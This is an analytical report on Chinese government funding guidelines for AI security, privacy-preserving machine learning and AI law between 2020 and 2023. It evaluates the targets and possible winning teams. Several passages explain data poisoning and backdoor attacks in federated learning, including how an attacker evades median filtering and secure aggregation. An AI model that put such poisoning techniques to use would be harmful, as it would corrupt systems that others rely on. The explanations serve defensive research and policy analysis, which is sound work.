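
### How demanding the targets were

Some of the assessment indicators are too vague to measure. The team had to create a "theoretical system" for the autonomous defense of large AI systems and propose at least three automated attack and defense techniques that recognize malicious attacks and use collective intelligence to make systems robust. MOST set no success rate for these techniques, so one that stopped a tenth of attacks could count as much as one that stopped nearly all.

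The target for formal verification looks more exact. The team had to cover at least three common types of deep-learning model and one common development framework, for models with at least a million parameters. Parameters are the numbers a network learns, such as the weights 2 and −1 in the linear example. The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a model is to verify. A linear classifier with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 classes has a million weights, and the simple sum is enough to certify it. The collision-avoidance networks have about 13,000 parameters each, yet Reluplex needed many hours to check some of their properties.

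MOST did not specify the property to prove, the size of the permitted changes, the share of inputs to certify or the time allowed. These omissions matter because almost any network is robust if the changes are small enough.

In 2020, most exact verifiers could not handle a million parameters, but approximate ones could. Researchers at ETH Zurich released GPUPoly that year and certified a 34-layer network with a million neurons in a few hundredths of a second, though the networks they used had been specially trained. Cohen and colleagues had already applied smoothing to an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. They certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes with a total size of 0.5. A strict reviewer might not accept a statistical guarantee as formal verification. Even so, a good team could probably have met the target as written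 with existing methods, if it chose its networks and properties carefully. Certifying three widely used models as their makers had trained them, against changes that a real attacker would make, was much harder.

For networks with about a hundred million parameters, MOST asked for defense and performance tests that respond in near real time, but not proofs. This distinction was sensible because most teams could not prove anything useful about networks of that size. Such models were already common in 2020, including the image classifier VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, and the larger version of Google's language model BERT, with 340 million.

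The hardware target matters because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while chips round their results, and different chips round differently. Engineers also compress a network's weights to fit small devices, which changes the network slightly, so a proof about the original may not hold for the version in a car or a phone. MOST was therefore right to ask for verification of software and hardware together, but it did not require the team to show that a proof still holds on a different chip.

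Verifiers have improved considerably since then. The tool α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the international competition for neural-network verifiers since 2021, can handle image networks with millions of parameters, so a million parameters is no longer an ambitious target for image classifiers. The 2022 competition even included VGG-16, but only for very limited changes to the input images.

The target now means little for language models. The largest open ones have a trillion parameters or more, and size is only part of the difficulty. An attacker can rewrite a whole prompt instead of slightly changing each number in the input. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer either, so the claim that a model never gives one cannot be stated precisely enough to prove.

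### Who could afford to apply

MOST also made the task subject to the two-to-one matching requirement by moving it out of basic theory, so central funds would cover at most a third of the project.

Matching funds are easiest to find when a company can profit from the result. The inspection system in task 2.5, for example, could save a manufacturer money within a few years. A theorem about neural network robustness has no obvious buyer, and a company gains little from a better attack on its own products. The matching requirement therefore put theorists at a particular disadvantage, even though much of the AI security task was theory.

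Matching funds can also influence the work. A company that pays for much of a project would probably rather fund a testing platform it can use than research into why verification fails for large networks. It may also be reluctant to publish serious weaknesses in its own models. But a platform is more likely to find users if companies helped pay for it.

MOST also applied these terms to tasks outside security. In its 2021 guideline, it kept a minimum ratio of two to one for nearly all tasks outside basic theory and raised it to four to one for two agricultural tasks. Task 2.1 was expensive because MOST treated it as a common technology.

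### The project at Zhejiang University

Zhejiang University in Hangzhou probably won the task. According to a profile from about 2023, the university's cybersecurity research center undertook MOST's first major research project on AI security. Task 2.1 fits this description, but the profile does not give the project's title or number, and MOST could have funded a second team.

The center was well placed to apply. Its head, Ren Kui, works on data security and AI security, and it had joint laboratories with Huawei, Alibaba and Ant Group, companies that could provide matching funds. One of its professors, Zhao Yongwang, had also developed formal verification methods for proving properties of operating systems, with applications in aerospace, though neural networks need different methods. The profile does not link Zhao to the AI security project or show whether the companies contributed to it.

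The project number may be 2020AAA0107700, which has the year followed by AAA, like the megaproject's numbers from 2018. None of Zhejiang University's accounts of its AI security work includes this number, so its connection with task 2.1 is unconfirmed.

The names of the sub-project leaders are also uncertain. A profile of the center from about 2025 lists Qin Zhan as leader of a sub-project in a Science and Technology Innovation 2030 project. Qin studies adversarial attacks, poisoned training data and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), which fits task 2.1 well. Wang Zhibo led a sub-project in the AI megaproject, but it could equally belong to the 2021 AI defense task. The university does not name the outside institutions that took part in either.

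Ren also joined the expert group for MOST's Cyberspace Security Governance program, according to a profile from about 2024. This would not break the rule against applying for tasks one helped write, because it is a different program. But the field seems small, since a leading recipient of research money in one program advises the ministry on another.

The best-documented product is AIcert, a platform for assessing the security of AI systems. Zhejiang University's *AI Security Assessment Platform AIcert* (2024) credits Ren with leading its development and lists several funders, including the AI megaproject, the Key R&D Program, the National Natural Science Foundation and Zhejiang province. AIcert therefore cannot be attributed to task 2.1 alone.

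AIcert's design nevertheless closely resembles the task. It assesses data, algorithms, models, development frameworks and complete systems. It also uses "swarm intelligence" to strengthen defenses. The phrase is probably a translation of the Chinese term that MOST used for collective intelligence. This feature is unusual in a security tool, and its presence in both texts is one of the better reasons to connect AIcert to the task.

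| Requirement in task 2.1 | Closest published feature or result of AIcert |
|---|---|
| Formal verification of three model types and one framework, with at least a million parameters | Security checks on algorithms and frameworks; no model types, sizes or proven properties |
| Three automated attack and defense techniques | Automated testing and defense through swarm intelligence; no success rates |
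| Three hardware environments | None named |
| Near-real-time tests for networks with some hundred million parameters | Tests of 35 open models; no response times |
| A platform for attack and defense exercises | An assessment platform; no account of exercises |
| A certification procedure | A published security assessment list for large models |

The team may have met every indicator without publishing the figures, since it had to report them only to the managing agency. The available material shows that the team built a working platform, but not how much progress it made on formal verification, the hardest part of the task.

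The Institute of Blockchain and Data Security in Hangzhou's High-Tech Zone (2024), which works with the university, says AIcert has been used in demonstration deployments at China Southern Power Grid, the train manufacturer CRRC Zhuzhou, the shopping site Taobao and Hangzhou's City Brain, a city management system. The institute does not report which weaknesses AIcert found or whether anyone fixed them.

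By 2024, the team had moved on to a problem that task 2.1 does not mention. It tested the 35 open models for the security of their training data, the content they generate, the questions they refuse to answer and weaknesses in the models themselves. Testing refusals with a large set of questions is useful, but it falls far short of a proof that covers every possible input. In August 2024, the institute announced that Hangzhou had approved another project under Ren, on security testing for large models. The stated reason was that China lacked automated ways to do this testing.

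## Secure and private machine learning, 2021 to 2023

Task 2.1 of the 2020 guideline dealt mostly with attacks on trained models. Attackers may also target a model during training, by adding false data to the training set or inferring private information from what the participants exchange. In 2021, the first year of the 14th Five-Year Plan, MOST opened a task on these problems in the AI megaproject. It also started a new cybersecurity program that year which, unlike its predecessor, included protecting AI models.

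### Task 2.6 of the AI megaproject

MOST's *2021 Guideline for the "New Generation Artificial Intelligence" Major Project* offered 534 million yuan for 21 tasks, slightly less than in 2020. Only Task 2.6, "Machine Learning under Data Security and Privacy Protection", is mainly about security. MOST wanted many devices or organizations to train a model together without pooling their data. It named homomorphic encryption, differential privacy and "multi-party trusted computing" as the tools. The team also had to detect and resist network attacks, adversarial examples and poisoned data, and make its methods fast enough for a very large number of devices.

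The third tool is unclear. Chinese researchers normally call joint calculation on secret inputs "secure (*anquan*) multi-party computation", but MOST wrote *kexin* ("trusted") instead of *anquan*. MOST may have meant the usual method, or trusted hardware that runs a program in a sealed part of a chip.

Little on the list was new. *Security Issues and Privacy Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wei Lifei, Chen Congcong, Zhang Lei and colleagues, 2020) had surveyed nearly the same threats and defenses nine months earlier. It treated homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation and differential privacy as separate techniques and compared the situations that suit each one. MOST wanted a single team to combine such methods, which is harder because some interfere with each other.

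### Training without pooling the data

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to many devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns only the new weights, or the changes to them. The server averages what it receives, sends out the result, and repeats the process for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Devices with more data usually count for more in the average. If one device has 100 examples and returns a weight of 2, and another has 300 and returns 6, the new weight is (100 × 2 + 300 × 6) / 400 = 5.

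Model updates can reveal the training data even though the data never leave the device. Suppose a simple model multiplies a person's age and number of hospital visits by two weights and adds a constant. It trains on one person, aged 30 with 5 visits, and its prediction is too high by 2. With the usual squared error, the gradient is proportional to 2 × 30 = 60 for the first weight, 2 × 5 = 10 for the second, and 2 for the constant. Anyone who sees these three numbers can divide the first two by the third to recover the exact age and number of visits. Data are harder to recover from the gradients of deep networks and larger batches, but Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images from deep network gradients in 2019.

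The server needs only the total of the devices' updates, so each device can hide its own. In secure aggregation, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose devices A, B and C hold the updates 4, 7 and 1. A and B agree on the mask 5, A and C on 9, and B and C on 6.

| Party | Private value | Masks | Number sent to the server |
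|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 and +9 | 18 |
| B | 7 | −5 and +6 | 8 |
| C | 1 | −9 and −6 | −14 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server can compute the sum, 12, but not each party's value. Real protocols keep only the remainder after division by a large number, so that the size of a message does not reveal the underlying value. If the parties divide by 100 and pick their masks uniformly at random from 0 to 99, C sends 86 instead of −14. The server adds 18, 8 and 86 to get 112, which again leaves a remainder of 12.

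The sum can still reveal something. If A learns the total, it can subtract its own 4 and conclude that B and C hold 8 together. If A and B also share their values with each other, they can work out C's. The masks also fail to cancel when a party drops out. Without C, the server gets 26, although A and B hold only 11. Phones often lose their connection, so in 2017 Bonawitz and colleagues at Google designed a protocol in which the remaining devices can help the server remove the leftover masks.

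The number of masks also grows quickly with the number of devices. If every device shares a mask with every other, three devices need three masks, but a million need about 500 billion. Later protocols reduce this number by having each device share masks with only a small random group of others.

MOST wanted the algorithms and communication to meet "actual needs" on a million devices, but it did not specify whether all of them had to take part in the same round. In 2019, Google's engineers described a federated learning system with about 10 million daily active devices, of which at most about 10,000 took part at once. Google had therefore passed the target two years before MOST set it, unless all million devices had to take part at once, in which case the target was about 100 times the number Google had described.

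The other indicators were looser. The methods had to work in at least four open-source frameworks, including Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore, and in services that span at least two settings. The jointly trained models needed "good" resistance to attack, but the indicators did not specify a success rate, a list of attacks or a limit on lost accuracy.

### Computing on encrypted data

Besides homomorphic encryption, task 2.6 covers semi-homomorphic schemes, which support only one kind of operation on encrypted data, such as addition.

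The Paillier scheme is a common example. With a very small key, it can encrypt 4 as 173 and 7 as 169. A server without the secret key multiplies these two numbers to get 29,237, then divides the product by 225, which leaves a remainder of 212. The holder of the secret key decrypts 212 and gets 11, the sum of 4 and 7. An attacker could break such a small key by hand, but real keys have hundreds of digits.

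Federated learning can combine updates using only addition. Running a neural network on encrypted data needs multiplication too, which requires fully homomorphic encryption. Craig Gentry built the first such scheme in 2009. In most of these schemes, each operation adds a little noise to the encrypted number, and the computer must run a slow refresh before there is too much noise to recover the answer. ReLU, a common activation function, is neither a sum nor a product, so engineers usually replace it with an approximation, which can make the network less accurate.

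### Limiting what the result reveals

Encryption hides the data during the calculation, but someone may still learn about a person from the finished model. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise.

An old survey method shows how this works. A researcher asks people whether they have ever driven drunk. Each person secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. People who have driven drunk answer yes with probability 3/4, and the others with probability 1/4, so no single answer proves whether that person has driven drunk. The researcher can still estimate the share p of people who have, because the expected share of yes answers is p/2 + 1/4. If 40% answer yes, for example, that suggests p is about 30%.

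Formally, a method M has ε-differential privacy if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set of results S and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. In the survey, the probabilities of an answer differ by a factor of at most 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

To train a model with differential privacy, engineers cap each person's contribution to the gradient and add random noise to the total. Privacy weakens with every round. By simple addition, a hundred rounds with ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of 10, which allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. More careful accounting gives a better guarantee, but the team must still trade some accuracy for privacy. MOST set no limit on ε, so a team could add very little noise and still call its method differentially private.

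### Poisoned data

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts what the model learns from. The attacker might mislabel training pictures or, in federated learning, send a false update from a device they control. If three devices send honest updates of 4, 7 and 1, the average is 4, but if the third sends 1,000 instead, the average rises to 337.

The server can protect itself by taking the median (the middle value), which is 4 in the honest case and 7 after the attack. But a careful attacker stays close to the normal range and plants a backdoor that only works on certain inputs. An honest participant can also look suspicious. For example, a hospital that treats a rare disease will send unusual updates, and discarding them makes the model worse for the hospital's patients.

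Secure aggregation makes detection much harder. In the earlier example, the server receives 18, 8 and −14, so it cannot take the median of the real values or notice that one of them is strange. MOST wanted joint training to be both private and robust, which is probably the hardest requirement in task 2.6. Each device could prove cryptographically that its update lies within set limits without revealing the update, but these proofs take extra computation on every device, and an update within the limits can still do harm.

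It is unclear who won task 2.6, or whether MOST funded it at all. One candidate is Wang Zhibo's sub-project at Zhejiang University.

MOST asked for similar methods in two other tasks. Task 2.8 covered training across institutions that kept their data separate, on networks that could grow to about a million nodes. Task 4.1 covered software that interviewed people during an epidemic, with federated learning and a blockchain to protect their answers. At least one provincial disease control center had to use the software for six months. Both tasks had detailed performance targets, but none for privacy.

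### The new cybersecurity program

MOST's *2021 Guideline for the "Cyberspace Security Governance" Key Special Program* offered 255 million yuan for 15 tasks. The program was meant to give China a self-reliant set of technologies for governing cyberspace by 2025. It covers internet infrastructure, data, harmful online activity, and new technologies. "Governance" has a broad meaning here, and later guidelines include tasks on steering public opinion and supporting police investigations.

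Task 1.5, "AI Security Defense and Evaluation Technology", was one of five tasks that MOST reserved for young scientists. It was to fund two projects at 3 million yuan each, or about 2.4% of the year's funding. Male project leaders had to be born in 1983 or later, and female leaders in 1981 or later. Each project could involve at most three institutions, could not have sub-projects, and had to finish within three years.

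Each team had to deliver:

- a theory for analyzing the vulnerability and robustness of AI models and evaluating their explainability
- at least five methods for detecting and blocking threats to classifiers
- at least three methods for removing bias from data and models
- at least five robust AI algorithms
- at least three methods for authenticating a model's integrity and tracing pirated copies
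- at least five methods for evaluating a model's security
- support for at least three common development frameworks, and for defense and evaluation at a scale of a hundred million parameters or more

This adds up to at least 21 methods, or about 143,000 yuan each. A team could perhaps count one method under two headings. The list still favors breadth, because a team could meet the target of five defenses with weak ones but not with a single excellent one.

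MOST named adversarial training and network distillation as defenses. Distillation trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network produces instead of on plain labels. Papernot and colleagues proposed this as a defense in 2016, but Carlini and Wagner had broken it by 2017. Newer versions transfer robustness from a large network to a smaller one, and the task may refer to these rather than to the broken defense.

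The 2020 security task did not include a target for bias. If a bank's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, the bank could aim for equal approval rates overall or for equal rates among applicants who would repay. An accurate model usually cannot achieve both if the two groups repay at different rates. MOST did not specify how to measure bias, so two teams could each remove it by their own measure and produce models that treat the same applicants differently.

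The target for model ownership is more practical. An owner can check a model's integrity by computing a short digital fingerprint of its weights, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. This does not help against a thief who alters the weights on purpose, so an owner can instead add a watermark by training the model to give odd answers to secret inputs. A model with ten classes that guessed at random would have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of giving the same odd answers to 20 secret pictures. Retraining can erase the watermark, and MOST did not require the tracing methods to survive retraining.

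MOST's *Draft for Comment on the 2021 Guideline* for this program has the same numerical targets as the final version but does not reserve the task for young scientists. MOST added the theory in the final version, which increased the work required even though the task was now limited to small grants. It also fixed an awkward sentence in the draft that, read literally, called for research into ways of copying, damaging and illegally distributing neural networks. The final version calls for defenses against these acts.

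A count of methods also does not show whether they work outside the laboratory. Li Mohan, Xu Yixiao, Sun Yanbin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*, still listed the lack of real scenarios in evaluation as a leading problem, along with weak overall planning and too little attention to large models.

Task 1.2, also for young scientists, covers privacy more generally. Its indicators include at least five kinds of local differential privacy, in which people add noise to their data before it leaves their device, as in the coin survey. The draft tied this work to "intelligent processing", but MOST removed the phrase, so a winning team did not have to apply its methods to machine learning.

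### Distributed learning and algorithm monitoring in 2022

MOST's *2022 Guideline for the "Cyberspace Security Governance" Key Special Program* allocates 366 million yuan to 26 tasks. Task 1.1, on the basic theory of data security in distributed learning, covers many of the same problems as task 2.6, but with better targets.

Distributed learning includes more than federated learning. *Trusted AI in Multiagent Systems* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides the field by what participants share, whether data, models, knowledge or results. MOST did not limit the task to one of these. It wanted ways to filter training data, protect privacy in both training and prediction, and verify that the model is secure.

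The table compares MOST's *Draft for Comment on the 2022 Guideline* with the final text.

| Subject | Draft | Final guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | At least three frameworks and five learning algorithms | Same |
| Encrypted data | Training within hours and prediction within seconds, for at least a million parameters; accuracy falls by at most 3% | Same |
| Training protected by random changes to the data or model | Accuracy falls by at most 3% | Same |
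| Training under attack | Detection of over 98% of "malicious attacks"; accuracy falls by at most 5% | Same figures, for attacks such as tampering and theft |
| Proof of security | None | Defined system and security models, stated assumptions and a systematic analysis |

The last row shows the most important change. Some protocols are secure if the server follows the rules but inspects the data, and fail if it breaks the rules. Others fail when half of the participants collude. If a team meets the accuracy target without stating its assumptions, it has not shown which attackers its system protects against.

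The targets for encrypted data were ambitious but realistic if "encrypted" includes data that the participants split into random shares. In 2022, Watson, Wagh and Popa trained a standard image classifier on such shares in a little over a day. Training on data under fully homomorphic encryption was much slower.

The 98% target is less impressive than it looks because MOST set no limit on false alarms. Suppose a server receives 10,000 updates, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that just meets the target catches 98 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the honest updates, it rejects another 495, so only about one in six rejected updates is malicious. The 5% limit on lost accuracy gives some protection against false alarms, since a server that rejects too many honest updates will train a poor model. But the two malicious updates the detector misses could be enough to plant a backdoor.

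MOST treated this task as basic research and required no matching funds. Task 2.8, on evaluating the security of AI models and monitoring their risks, was larger and required at least one yuan of matching funds for every yuan of central funding. MOST justified it by citing the state's need to govern the algorithms behind online services. China's new rules on recommendation algorithms had taken effect in March 2022, shortly before the final guideline appeared.

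The team had to map the threats to at least 100 kinds of algorithms and models, and detect at least 100 attack methods with at least 90% accuracy. It also had to build a sandbox, an isolated environment for watching how an algorithm behaves, and run it on a Chinese supercomputer. The draft required the sandbox to support a million nodes and 10 million network connections per second, but MOST dropped both figures from the final version.

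The platform built on this work was to monitor and evaluate "over 80%" of algorithms in key fields and operate in at least three provinces. The 80% target is the least realistic in the task. MOST did not define the key fields, and a research team cannot make companies open their algorithms for inspection, so coverage that broad would require a regulator.

In task 2.19, MOST wanted to evaluate the recommendation algorithms of at least ten online media platforms. The indicators concern control over information more than model security. The team had to track how "positive energy" and harmful content spread among groups of users, and get these users to see content outside their usual preferences.

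### No general task on AI models in 2023

The *2023 Guideline for the "Cyberspace Security Governance" Key Special Program* has 19 tasks and 228 million yuan in funding, but none of the tasks is devoted to the security of AI models in general. The section on new technologies covers industrial software, self-driving systems, industrial wireless networks and cloud computing. The reason for the change is unknown, and the guideline does not give one.

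The winners of the 2021 and 2022 AI tasks are also unclear. Wang Zhibo's sub-project cannot belong to task 1.5, which is in a different program and does not allow sub-projects.

The closest task in 2023 is task 2.2, on fully homomorphic encryption. MOST planned two young scientist projects with 2 million yuan each, and only universities with officially selected cybersecurity schools could lead them. It dropped the rule that young scientists had to cover everything in a task, which had made task 1.5 so broad.

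The targets are unusually clear. The system must run at least three kinds of machine-learning model on encrypted data, including the image classifier ResNet-50. It must classify at least 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly on average, and take no more than 400 seconds per image on a single processor core. Without encryption, an ordinary computer can classify the same image in a small fraction of a second. At 400 seconds each, the 10,000 test images would take one core about 46 days.

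MOST also wanted users to be able to check the answer, because a dishonest server could save time by running a simpler model or returning a random result, and encryption alone would not expose the fraud. The system must verify the calculation in a hostile environment, and the check must add less than 20% to the computing time. This confirms only that the server ran the agreed model correctly, so it would not reveal whether someone had poisoned that model in training.

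## The 2022 tasks on AI law and on trustworthy foundation models

In 2022, the AI megaproject moved beyond attacks and privacy, and MOST offered money for research on the laws that should govern AI and on foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. MOST's *2022 Guideline for the "New Generation Artificial Intelligence" Major Project* offered 472 million yuan for 16 tasks, and only registered users of the ministry's application system could open the document. It appeared on 12 August, about three months after the *Draft for Comment on the 2022 Guideline*. In the final guideline, MOST added a numerical target for trustworthiness but did not specify how to measure it. Both texts predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November.

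### Safety as a bottleneck for more general AI

Task 1.1 covers basic theory, algorithms and chips for "more general" AI. MOST named safety and trustworthiness (*anquan kexin*) as one of four bottlenecks in this research, alongside AI's ability to generalize, cooperate and evolve. Safety therefore appears here as a condition for progress.

The wording did not require every team to work on safety, because applicants could choose which parts of the task to take on. A team designing a new kind of chip, for example, could ignore safety. In August, MOST reserved the task for young scientists and set aside 40 million yuan for up to eight projects, with at most 5 million each. Two leaders from different disciplines could share a project. Applicants wrote their own indicators, which had to be concrete and include a comparison with existing results. It is unclear how many of the winning teams, if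 any, chose safety.

### Foundation models in the draft and final texts

In task 3.3, MOST wanted new architectures and training methods, models that work across languages and kinds of data, and ways to shrink large models. It also wanted teams to give models a "cognitive architecture", a structure for representing and using knowledge. MOST expected this to make the models much more trustworthy and their behavior easier to explain.

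| Subject | May draft | August final text |
|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | Very large models that are more intelligent, explainable and efficient | Same aim, but only as encouragement in the application notes |
| Open-source product | A tool for self-supervised learning on several kinds of data | Training algorithms for multimodal models, and a code library |
| Generality, robustness and transfer to new fields | "Significant" improvement | Same |
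| Trustworthiness | No target | A 20% gain after the team adds knowledge, with a significance test |
| Compression | Small models with the best performance for their computing power | Same |
| Training on Chinese chips | At least 1,000 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
| Models with over 100 billion parameters | Training at least 100 times more efficient | No efficiency target |
| Standard benchmarks | Internationally leading results | Same |
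| Common tests | None | Public tests on a platform that the megaproject designates |
| License | None specified | A permissive open-source license |
| Projects | Number and length not stated | Up to eight one-year projects, with further support for the best |

The new target added an indicator for trustworthy models, which had none in May. But MOST also let applicants choose part of the content and the indicators that went with it, so a team that worked only on compression did not have to make its model more trustworthy.

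MOST changed task 3.1, on cooperation between people and machines, in a similar way. The draft required the machine to predict how a situation would develop with more than 80% accuracy and to infer people's intentions with more than 70%. In August, MOST replaced both figures with a target of a 20% increase in users' trust in the system. A confident tone or a pleasant screen may raise users' trust without making the system more trustworthy. In self-driving, one of the uses listed in the task, a driver who trusts the machine too much may stop watching the road.

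### What a 20% gain can mean

MOST did not specify how to calculate the 20% gain in trustworthiness. If a team measures trustworthiness by the share of factual questions that a model answers correctly, and the model starts at 60%, a 20% gain could mean 72% (a fifth more correct answers), 80% (20 percentage points more) or 68% (a fifth fewer errors).

The difficulty of the target also depends on the model's starting accuracy. If the target means a fifth more correct answers, a model at 10% could meet it by rising to 12%, but a model at 90% could not, because it would have to answer 108% of the questions correctly.

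Factual accuracy is also only one possible measure of trustworthiness. *Research on the Construction of Trusted AI Standards System* (Cheng and Peng, 2023) defines trustworthy AI as explainable, free of discrimination and secure in its handling of data. Adding knowledge to a model might help make it explainable but has no obvious effect on discrimination or data security.

A team that combined all three would have to decide how much each counts. Suppose a model scores 50 out of 100 for explainability, 70 for non-discrimination and 60 for data security, and added knowledge changes these scores to 80, 65 and 60. The simple average rises from 60 to about 68, a gain of 14%, which misses the target. If explainability counts for half and the others for a quarter each, the gain is 24%, which meets the target even though the model discriminates more than it did before.

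The significance test guards against lucky results. If the original model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the improved one answers 72 of another 100 correctly, the relative gain is 20%. But two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result isn't significant at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 questions each, the same percentages would easily be significant.

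Even then, the test shows only that some gain exists. With 1,000 questions each, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so a measured gain of 12 points could really be 8, or about 13% of the original score. With 10,000 questions each, even a rise from 60% to 62% would be statistically significant. A stricter rule would require the low end of the margin of error to be above a 20% gain.

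The choice of questions can matter more than the statistics. If a team adds a database of medicines and then asks about those medicines, the model's answers will almost certainly improve a lot, but this is weak evidence of how well it answers on other subjects. A fair comparison also needs a second model that receives the same amount of extra training on ordinary text, because the gain might come from the training rather than the added knowledge.

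Common tests could solve much of this problem by giving every team the same questions and the same definition. MOST made the results an important basis for judging finished projects and deciding which teams would receive more money, but it did not name the platform or state whether the tests would cover trustworthiness. Public tests also have a weakness, because their questions may have been in a model's training data.

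### The task on AI law

Task 5.6, on legislation for trustworthy AI, needed a definition of trustworthiness just as much. MOST wanted the team to study five subjects, beginning with how well existing law works when AI is involved. For example, a rule that holds a manufacturer liable for defects present at sale is hard to apply to a product that keeps learning afterwards. The team had to examine such rules and draw up a roadmap for new legislation.

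It also had to plan a system of data law suited to AI development. China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law had taken effect in 2021, so much of the work would concern how these laws apply to training data and what they don't cover.

MOST asked for research on the transparency, fairness, inclusiveness, controllability and accountability of algorithms, followed by legislative proposals and a design for algorithm audits. An auditor could, for example, send a hiring program 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the two results differ. This can expose discrimination without access to the code, but establishing who is responsible requires records of who chose the data and who approved the program for use. MOST did not specify who should carry out the audits or what should happen to a company that fails one.

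The fourth subject was graded product risk. Under such a system, a company might be free to sell a program that recommends music but have to test one that reads X-rays. The law sets the duties for each grade, and technical standards help decide which grade a product belongs in. Grading works less well for foundation models, because the same model can do both. MOST was funding foundation models under the same guideline but did not mention them in the law task.

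The last subject was the legal environment for industries such as self-driving cars, medical AI and AI in the courts. Here, MOST wanted proposals that would promote the industry. The same team therefore had to propose both limits on AI companies and ways to help them grow. This is normal in writing economic law, but it meant the team was not working only on safety.

MOST required no matching funds for task 5.6 but kept the two-to-one minimum for every other task in the group. The exception made sense because few companies would pay for a study of their own legal duties.

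### From two draft laws to twenty documents

Between May and August, MOST barely changed the law task's research content but changed its indicators more. It also dropped "strategic" from the title and renumbered the task from 5.5 to 5.6.

| Subject | May draft | August final text |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Analysis of at least 10 legal regimes | Same |
| Product risk | One system for identifying and evaluating risks | Same, with at least three kinds of risk |
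| Key industries | Assessment of the legal environment in at least two | Same |
| Law as an academic subject | A development plan | Same, with use at three or more universities |
| Social experiments | Five | At least five |
| AI law knowledge platform | One | One, searchable for at least five countries and 10 topics |
| Documents | Five policy memos, two draft laws, two technical standards, two research reports and 10 survey reports | At least 20 legislative proposals, technical standards, reports and similar documents |

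Most of the changes make the task more demanding, but the last one probably makes it easier. In May, MOST asked for two *lifa jianyigao*, a term that normally means a complete draft law with numbered articles. In August, it asked only for legislative proposals, which can be a few pages of advice, and set no minimum for each kind of document. The task still requires proposals on algorithms, product risk and industry, but most of the 20 documents could be reports.

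The most unusual requirement for a legal project is the social experiments, in which researchers study what happens when people use AI in a real setting. Suppose several city offices start using a program to screen license applications, and the average wait falls from 20 days to 12. If the wait also falls from 20 days to 17 in similar offices without the program, the program probably accounts for only five of the eight days saved. MOST did not require a comparison group or a minimum number of participants, so an experiment could be anything from a careful trial like this one to a short survey.

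### A possible winner in Wuhan

The winner of task 5.6 is uncertain. The best lead is a seminar that the law school of Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan held on 20 June 2024 under the heading of a MOST major project on "New Generation AI Legislation". The school's report on the seminar (2024) does not include a task, project number or project leader.

Some of the seminar's content fits the task well. The dean, Wang Xigen, lectured on regulating AI and on developing digital law as an academic subject, which was one of the less obvious indicators. Other speakers discussed self-driving cars and AI in the courts, and visiting Oxford students were to take part in experiments on judicial uses of AI. But a law school interested in AI would probably cover these subjects anyway. The school may have led the project, led a sub-project or simply hosted the event. Its report does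 not mention any legislative proposal from the project.

### The scholars' draft laws

Several groups of scholars have published complete drafts of an AI law since 2023, and any of them could in principle have drawn on the project. The earliest appeared in August 2023. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), an English translation, credits the draft to a separate research project of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences on AI ethics review. Task 5.6 is also unlikely to have contributed much, because the draft came out only a year after the guideline, and some earlier megaproject teams had not started by that stage.

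Two more drafts had appeared by 2024, a second version of the Model Law and a separate scholars' draft. In the journal symposium *The AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility*, Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024) discussed what such a law should contain. The editors wrote in their introduction that the mainstream view among scholars favoured faster legislation, but that scholars still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

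No available evidence connects either 2024 draft with task 5.6. Similar content would not establish a link, because almost any draft AI law has to deal with data, algorithms and risk.

Zhejiang University, which probably won the 2020 AI security task, published its own draft AI law in the autumn of 2026. The drafters came from its law school and several institutes for legislation and digital law. A newly formed team spent nearly half a year on the draft and cut it from 174 articles to 99, according to a Red Star News (2026) interview with the legal scholar Sun Xiaoxia. Scholars told Caixin (2026), in *Zhejiang University's Draft AI Law*, that the draft protects users' rights while reducing repeated compliance checks and the burden on small companies. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the team used material from a project under task 5.6, although such a project could have produced useful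 material by then.

### Rules without a general law

China had also introduced binding rules by this time. Measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. The labels make it easier to trace who made a file, which serves accountability, one of the aims of task 5.6. In *How Can Legislation Help Solve the Problems of AI Governance?*, Zhong Yiming (2026) cites a case where such labels helped a university team trace a false news story in 12 hours, compared with an earlier average of 72. This is only one case, and Zhong notes that plenty of AI content still has no label.

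It is unclear whether task 5.6 influenced either set of rules. The 2023 measures came too early for a three-to-five-year project to have finished. The timing of the labeling rules fits better, but regulators and companies could easily have developed a technical requirement for metadata without help from a legal research project.

Neither set of rules is a law passed by the national legislature. Zeng Lin, a lawyer whom Zhong interviewed, explained that the 2023 measures rank as departmental rules. A court can use them to judge whether a company took enough care, but not as the direct basis for finding copyright infringement. The law on training models on copyrighted books therefore remains unsettled, even though the measures require companies to respect intellectual property.

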